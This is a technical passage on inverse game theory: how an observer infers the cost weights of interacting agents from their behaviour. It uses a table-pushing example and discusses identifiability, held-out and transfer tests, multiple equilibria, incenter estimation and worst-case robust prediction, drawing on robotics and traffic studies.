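Each of these methods assumes how costs turn into behavior, or at least how far behavior may stray from the best action. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, consider an observer who has to infer that relationship too. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which can be any procedure that turns rewards into behavior. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward. So knowing what an agent would do in every possible situation isn't enough to deduce its reward function.

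Player 1 in the table game always pushes half of whatever distance player 2 leaves. At least three explanations fit:

- q1 = r1 = 1, and the player minimizes its cost.
- q1 = r1 = −1, and the player maximizes its cost.
- Both weights are zero, and the player pushes this way out of habit.

These explanations make the same predictions for every starting position and every push by player 2, so new partners and new starting positions can't separate them. Such variation can separate candidate weights when the observer knows how the player chooses. The ambiguity between β and the weights is a mild form of the same problem, and allowing a negative β would add the player who maximizes its cost to the possible explanations.

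Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer can't reject the strange explanations as too complicated if complexity means the length of the shortest computer program. Turning a minimizer into a maximizer takes only a couple of minus signs, and the habit explanation is hardly longer than a description of the behavior itself. A realistic account of a person's preferences and biases is probably longer than either. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions that don't come from the behavior.

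One reply is that such assumptions can be tested where the costs are known. In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets the payoffs and can see how people depart from the best choice. Mehr and colleagues cite experiments of this kind in which quantal response predicted people's choices well and Nash equilibrium was far off. This is good evidence for the noise model, but it assumes that the participants wanted the money. Applying the result to driving also assumes that people make similar mistakes on the road. The reply therefore doesn't refute the argument, but it gives the observer a better reason for choosing one assumption over another.

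Another reply is that a planner may not need to separate preferences from irrationality. If two explanations predict the same behavior in every situation, a robot that only needs to avoid a collision can use either. It still has to watch for explanations that fit the recordings so far equally well but predict different behavior in new situations. For example, a player who always pushes by 0.4 out of habit looks like a cost minimizer until player 2 leaves, when the minimizer would push by 0.5.

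A robot that is supposed to help has to do more than predict. It should push the table toward the mark whether player 1 is minimizing its cost or maximizing the negative of that cost, because both describe the same goal.

But if player 1's cost really has negative weights and the player keeps choosing the worst action for itself, the robot should push the table away from the mark. The robot can't tell from player 1's behavior which of these is true.

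## Testing an estimate before relying on it

No recording can show whether a player minimizes a cost or maximizes its negative, but an observer can still test whether a fitted game predicts what the players do. The tests get harder as the predictions move away from the data used for fitting. An observer can compare the game's predictions with:

1. the recording it used to fit the weights
2. later time steps of that recording, which it held back
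3. new recordings that start from other positions
4. recordings from after a change in the dynamics or in one of the agents

### Passing three tests with the wrong weights

In the two-push table game with feedback play, position weights of (1, 1) and (0.5, 2) produce the same path because the players merely exchange roles. The table below gives the position after each push for both candidates:

| Situation | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (0.5, 2) |
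|---|---|---|
| Start at 1, as recorded | 0.34, 0.14 | 0.34, 0.14 |
| Start at 3 | 1.02, 0.41 | 1.02, 0.41 |
| Heavier table, which moves half as far per push | 0.62, 0.45 | 0.62, 0.45 |
| Slippery floor, so half of player 2's push is lost | 0.38, 0.18 | 0.48, 0.27 |
| Player 2 leaves | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.55, 0.36 |

Reproducing the recorded trajectory shows only that the features are flexible enough to describe it, which is almost guaranteed when there are few data points. Failing to reproduce it is more informative, because it means that the model is inadequate or that the search missed the best weights.

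Testing an estimate on held-out time steps reveals weights that fit the noise, but these steps often depend on the weights in much the same way as the earlier ones, so wrong weights can still predict them well. Suppose the observer sees only the first position, 0.340, and wrongly assumes that player 2 never pushes. A ratio q1/r1 of 1.36 then fits exactly and predicts a second position of 0.144. The true value is 0.136, and a sensor with an error of 0.01 wouldn't detect the difference of 0.008.

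Testing the estimate from new starting points reveals features that work only along one path, such as a mark in the wrong place. As before, this can't distinguish between the two candidates.

Changing the game separates the candidates only if the change affects the two players differently. A heavier table slows both players equally, so swapping them still leaves the path unchanged. The slippery floor and player 2's departure break this symmetry.

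A failed prediction after such a change can also mislead. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1) but player 1 hasn't noticed that player 2 is gone. Player 1 pushes by 0.449 as usual, and the table stops at 0.55 after the first push, almost exactly the position predicted from the wrong weights. The observer has to make sure the agents know about the change, or wait until they have adapted to it.

All of this assumes that the observer sees only the table. Measuring the pushes would distinguish the candidates in the first test, so comparing actions as well as positions is worthwhile whenever a sensor can measure the actions.

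### People steering robots past each other

Karg and colleagues tested a game model on four pairs of people. In each pair, the two people used game controllers to steer simulated robots past each other. Each person had five seconds to steer their robot to a marked point without hitting the other robot or the edge of the field, and the two weren't allowed to talk. After ten practice runs, each pair completed ten recorded trials. In 26 of the 40 recorded trials, both robots reached their targets without a collision.

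The model assumed open-loop play and gave each person eight features, covering speed, distance to the target along the way and at the end, and closeness to the other robot. Karg and colleagues fitted the weights to each trial twice, once with the fast residual method and once with the much slower direct search for the smallest trajectory error.

In 19 of the 26 trials, their solver couldn't compute an equilibrium for the residual weights. When it could, the trajectory error was usually much larger than with the direct search. In one trial it was about 1,200, compared with 258 for the direct search, and in another it was 5 × 10¹⁶, compared with 602. Such failures would be expected if the features are wrong, since the residual can be trusted only if, among other conditions, the right features are known.

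The direct search didn't make the model fit people's trajectories well either. On trajectories that the game itself had generated, Karg and colleagues had reached an error of about 13, roughly what a correct model can achieve. With people, the smallest errors ranged from 250 to 777.

Much of this error came from the speeds. In one of the best trials, the positions accounted for only 64 of the total error of 258. In the model, a person's speed rises and falls once on the way to a single goal, but the recorded speeds had several peaks, at different times for the two players. Karg and colleagues infer that the participants steered toward an intermediate point, watched what the other person did, and then chose the next point. Some participants also reacted late, and the model does not include reaction time.

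In most trials by three of the pairs, the predicted positions still followed the recorded ones well. In the fourth pair, one participant sometimes took a wide detour around the other robot, and the model failed to predict even the general shape of that path. Karg and colleagues conclude that the game doesn't adequately describe how people avoid each other, but that it may be good enough for planning collision-free paths.

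That second conclusion would need a harder test. They compared each fitted game with the same trial they had used to fit it. They also gave the model the robots' actual final positions and the trial's duration, neither of which a robot knows when it has to plan during the encounter.

### Unfamiliar drivers and tighter gaps

The error can be much larger in a more realistic test than in the first one. The games that Khakpour and colleagues fitted to city traffic reproduced the recorded vehicles with an average error of 1.00 meter. On 96 vehicles left out of the fitting, with only each vehicle's route given, the error was 7.42 meters. The reproduction error is clearly a poor guide to prediction error, although a planner on the road would do better than 7.42 meters if it could also use the other driver's recent motion.

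Comparing an estimate's prediction error with those of other models makes it easier to judge. Khakpour and colleagues divided the vehicles into ten groups and predicted each group from the other nine. The game model's error was 7.42 meters, which was 3.61 meters lower than a standard rule-based simulator's and 0.93 meters lower than an inverse reinforcement learning model's.

They also tested two variants of their model, one in which each vehicle plans independently and one in which the vehicles cooperate. Nothing else changed, so the comparison isolates the effect of the equilibrium assumption. The original game model was better by 0.33 and 0.32 meters. These differences are statistically significant but only about a tenth of the model's lead over the simulator, so most of that lead must come from other parts of the model, such as its cost features and lane routes.

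Khakpour and colleagues then simulated conflicts tighter than any in the recordings, and 43 percent ended in a collision. The recordings hadn't identified two of the weights that mattered in these conflicts, one on predicted conflicts with crossing traffic and one on steering effort. They chose new values for these weights to meet targets for safety and comfort, and added a much larger penalty for contact. Together, these changes eliminated the collisions. The new values make the simulator safer, but they are design choices and don't reveal what the recorded drivers cared about.

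The assumed type of game needs testing too. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (2026) measures when vehicles in real traffic begin to respond to each other and whether the order of their responses stays the same. In some encounters the drivers act at the same time, in some they take turns, and in others one driver consistently leads. An average error over all encounters could therefore hide that a model works for one kind and fails for another.

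### Moving the weights to new dynamics

A planner may need weights from one vehicle to predict how the same driver will handle another. In *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, Ren and Kamgarpour study how much this can cost the players. Write w for the true weights, ŵ for the estimated ones, and γ(w) for the equilibrium strategies that weights w produce under the new dynamics. The estimate is ν-transferable if

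|Ji(γ(ŵ); w) − Ji(γ(w); w)| ≤ ν for every player i and all the new dynamics under consideration.

Both costs use the true weights w, so ν measures the effect of acting on the wrong ones. Suppose the estimation error and the change in the dynamics are both at most ε. For linear-quadratic games without constraints, Ren and Kamgarpour prove that ν is then at most proportional to

ε T⁶ (Nξ²)^(cT²),

where T is the number of time steps, N is the number of agents, c is a constant, and ξ is a number above 1 that bounds the size of the matrices in the game. The bound grows only linearly with ε, but exponentially with the square of the horizon. With two agents, T = 10, ξ = 1.5 and c = 1, the last factor is already about 10⁶⁵. The theorem is therefore useful for the linear relationship it establishes, but not for calculating a safety margin.

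The theorem doesn't require the weights to be unique. If two sets of weights give the same strategies under the old dynamics, a small change in the dynamics can make the strategies differ only slightly. But the observer has to know the strategies, and matching the observed path isn't enough to identify them. In the two-push game with true weights (1, 1) and the old dynamics, player 1's cost is 0.177. With the strategies for (0.5, 2), it would be 0.092, because player 2 would do most of the pushing.

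In a simulation of three cars at an intersection, the median difference in cost grew linearly up to an ε of 0.075 and faster after that. At 0.1, the cars no longer followed the original crossing paths.

Ren and Kamgarpour also ran an experiment with three small wheeled robots. They computed an equilibrium for the lab floor, inferred weights from it, and used those weights to control the robots on four surfaces:

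| Surface | Average difference in cost | Change in dynamics ε |
|---|---|---|
| Lab floor | 0.77 | 0 |
| Paper | 2.46 | 0.195 |
| Fabric | 6.13 | 0.618 |
| Wet floor | 42.25 | 2.81 |

The first three rows lie almost exactly on a straight line, and extending that line would give a difference of about 25 on the wet floor. The wheels slipped there and the robots didn't move, so that run is better evidence about the motion model than about the weights.

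Ren and Kamgarpour tested transfer under favorable conditions. They measured how the wheels behaved on each surface and gave the planner the updated dynamics. They also started from strategies they had computed themselves, so the result doesn't show that weights inferred from people would transfer equally well. The theorem doesn't cover a change in one of the agents, such as a new partner with different costs.

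### Right weights, wrong equilibrium

Even perfect weights can lead to a wrong prediction if the game has several equilibria. Two people who meet in a corridor can each step to their left or their right. *Flow improvement caused by agents who ignore traffic rules* (2009) describes this as a game in which both get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Both stepping left and both stepping right are equilibria. In a third, each chooses at random and they block each other half the time. The third is unlikely to last, because people learn that a shared convention works better, but the payoffs don't determine which convention they will settle on.

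Karg and colleagues ran into this problem in their robot study, where passing on the left and passing on the right were often both equilibria. They solved each game twice, starting the second time from a mirror image of the first solution, and kept whichever result was closer to the recording. This is a sensible way to judge the weights because it doesn't penalize them for the solver's choice of side, but a robot can't choose between solutions this way when it has to predict the side before it sees the path.

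When a game has several equilibria, a test should report both the error for the equilibrium closest to the recorded trajectory and the error for the equilibrium the planner would have chosen on its own. If the first is small and the second is large, the weights may be fine and the planner needs a better way to choose between equilibria.

Replanning sometimes resolves a mismatch between agents' plans. Le Cleac'h and colleagues tested this with their solver *ALGAMES* (2021) in simulations of two cars merging on a ramp. The cars solved the game separately from very different starting guesses, so each might plan to let the other go first. Most of these mismatches disappeared quickly. In the rest, each car's solution stayed nearly constant, so waiting longer wouldn't have helped.

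For such cases, they suggest estimating which equilibrium the other car is following and switching to it. Peters and colleagues' particle filter does this when the costs are known.

### Choosing one member of the solution set

Several sets of weights may pass every test the observer can run. If a planner needs a single set, an arbitrary choice could lie at the edge of what the data allow. In *Inverse Game Theory*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose choosing the incenter, the point farthest from its nearest edge.

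Cui and colleagues' method assumes that the observer sees the actions and that the costs are linear in the weights. Each alternative action then rules out the weights that would have given it a lower cost than the observed action. The remaining weights form a cone, because rescaling them doesn't change which action has the lower cost. The incenter is the direction inside the cone that makes the largest angle with the nearest edge. To find it, they solve a convex problem for the shortest weight vector that is at least 1 away from every edge.

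Suppose player 1 in the one-push table game can push only by 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, and chooses 0.4 while player 2 pushes by 0.2. A push of 0.2 would have had a lower cost if q1/r1 were below 0.6, and a push of 0.6 would have had a lower cost if q1/r1 were above 1.67. These limits correspond to angles of 31 and 59 degrees in a plot of q1 against r1. The incenter is halfway between them, at 45 degrees. This gives a ratio of 1, which happens to be the true value.

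The data determine the edges, and the incenter tolerates a larger shift in them than any other choice. But the angles depend on the units. If the observer measured the table's position in centimeters and the pushes in meters, the incenter would correspond to a ratio of 1.13 in the original units.

Continuous actions leave infinitely many alternatives to check, so Cui and colleagues minimize the average violation plus a penalty on large weights. This version also produces an estimate when the players aren't in exact equilibrium and no weights fit perfectly.

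In 50 simulated games in which three firms chose how much to produce, the best version of the incenter method had an average weight error of 0.56, compared with 1.09 for the best competing method. Its error in the predicted quantities was 1.2, compared with 3.2. It also used prior knowledge about the shape of the firms' utilities, but a version without that knowledge still beat the competing methods. The incenter is therefore a better default than an arbitrary choice, but it can still be far from the true weights. If the weight vectors have length 1, an error of 0.56 is an angle of about 33 degrees.

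### Guarding against the worst candidate

Some decisions don't require choosing a set of weights at all. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose the decision x that does best in the worst case:

minimize over x the maximum of L(w, x) over all w in the solution set,

where L(w, x) is the loss from decision x if w is the truth. The smallest achievable worst-case loss measures how uninformative the data are for that particular decision. If it is below what the application can tolerate, the remaining ambiguity doesn't matter. If it isn't, the observer needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

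In their example, the decision is a number that measures how strongly a person prefers one way of driving down a road to another. Given six pieces of evidence about the person's preferences, the number could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which is off by at most 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward that fits the evidence could be off by 1.64. The true answer was 0.39, but the range includes both positive and negative numbers, so the evidence didn't establish which way the person preferred.

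The same rule applies to predicting where the table stops after player 2 leaves. The prediction is 0.20 under candidate (1, 1) and 0.36 under candidate (0.5, 2). Predicting the midpoint, 0.28, limits the error to 0.08, while choosing one of the two arbitrarily could give an error of 0.16.

If a pedestrian will step either left or right, averaging predictions in this way gives a path straight ahead, which the pedestrian won't take. The loss should therefore measure the consequences of the robot's action, such as a collision or a delay, rather than the distance between the predicted and actual paths. With that loss, the rule might have the robot slow down until the pedestrian has chosen a side.

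Lazzati and Metelli develop their theory for a single agent. In a game, the planner would have to solve for an equilibrium under every candidate, and each candidate may have several equilibria. The worst-case rule also gives an unlikely candidate as much influence as a likely one. If the observer has trustworthy probabilities for the candidates, minimizing the expected cost is better. The worst-case rule is better when the probabilities would be guesses or when a single mistake could be catastrophic.

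### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What it probably indicates |
|---|---|
| The residual is small, but the simulated trajectory is far from the recording | Wrong features, inconsistent measurements or insufficient optimality conditions |
| The solver finds no equilibrium for the fitted weights | Ill-conditioned weights, often from fitting the residual with the wrong features |
| Different starting guesses give different weights that fit equally well | Weights that the data don't identify |
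| The positions match, but the actions don't | Missing intermediate goals, reaction times or roles that the players have exchanged |
| The error is much larger for new drivers than for the recorded ones | Overfitting, or information in the first test that a planner wouldn't have |
| The game predicts no better than a model without interaction | Agents who barely affect each other, or the wrong type of game |
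| Estimates from early and late parts of a recording disagree | The wrong type of equilibrium, agents who are still learning or preferences that really change |
| Predictions fail only after a partner or the dynamics change | Ambiguous weights, false beliefs or agents who haven't noticed the change |
| The predicted path is a mirror image of the real one | Possibly correct weights with the wrong equilibrium |
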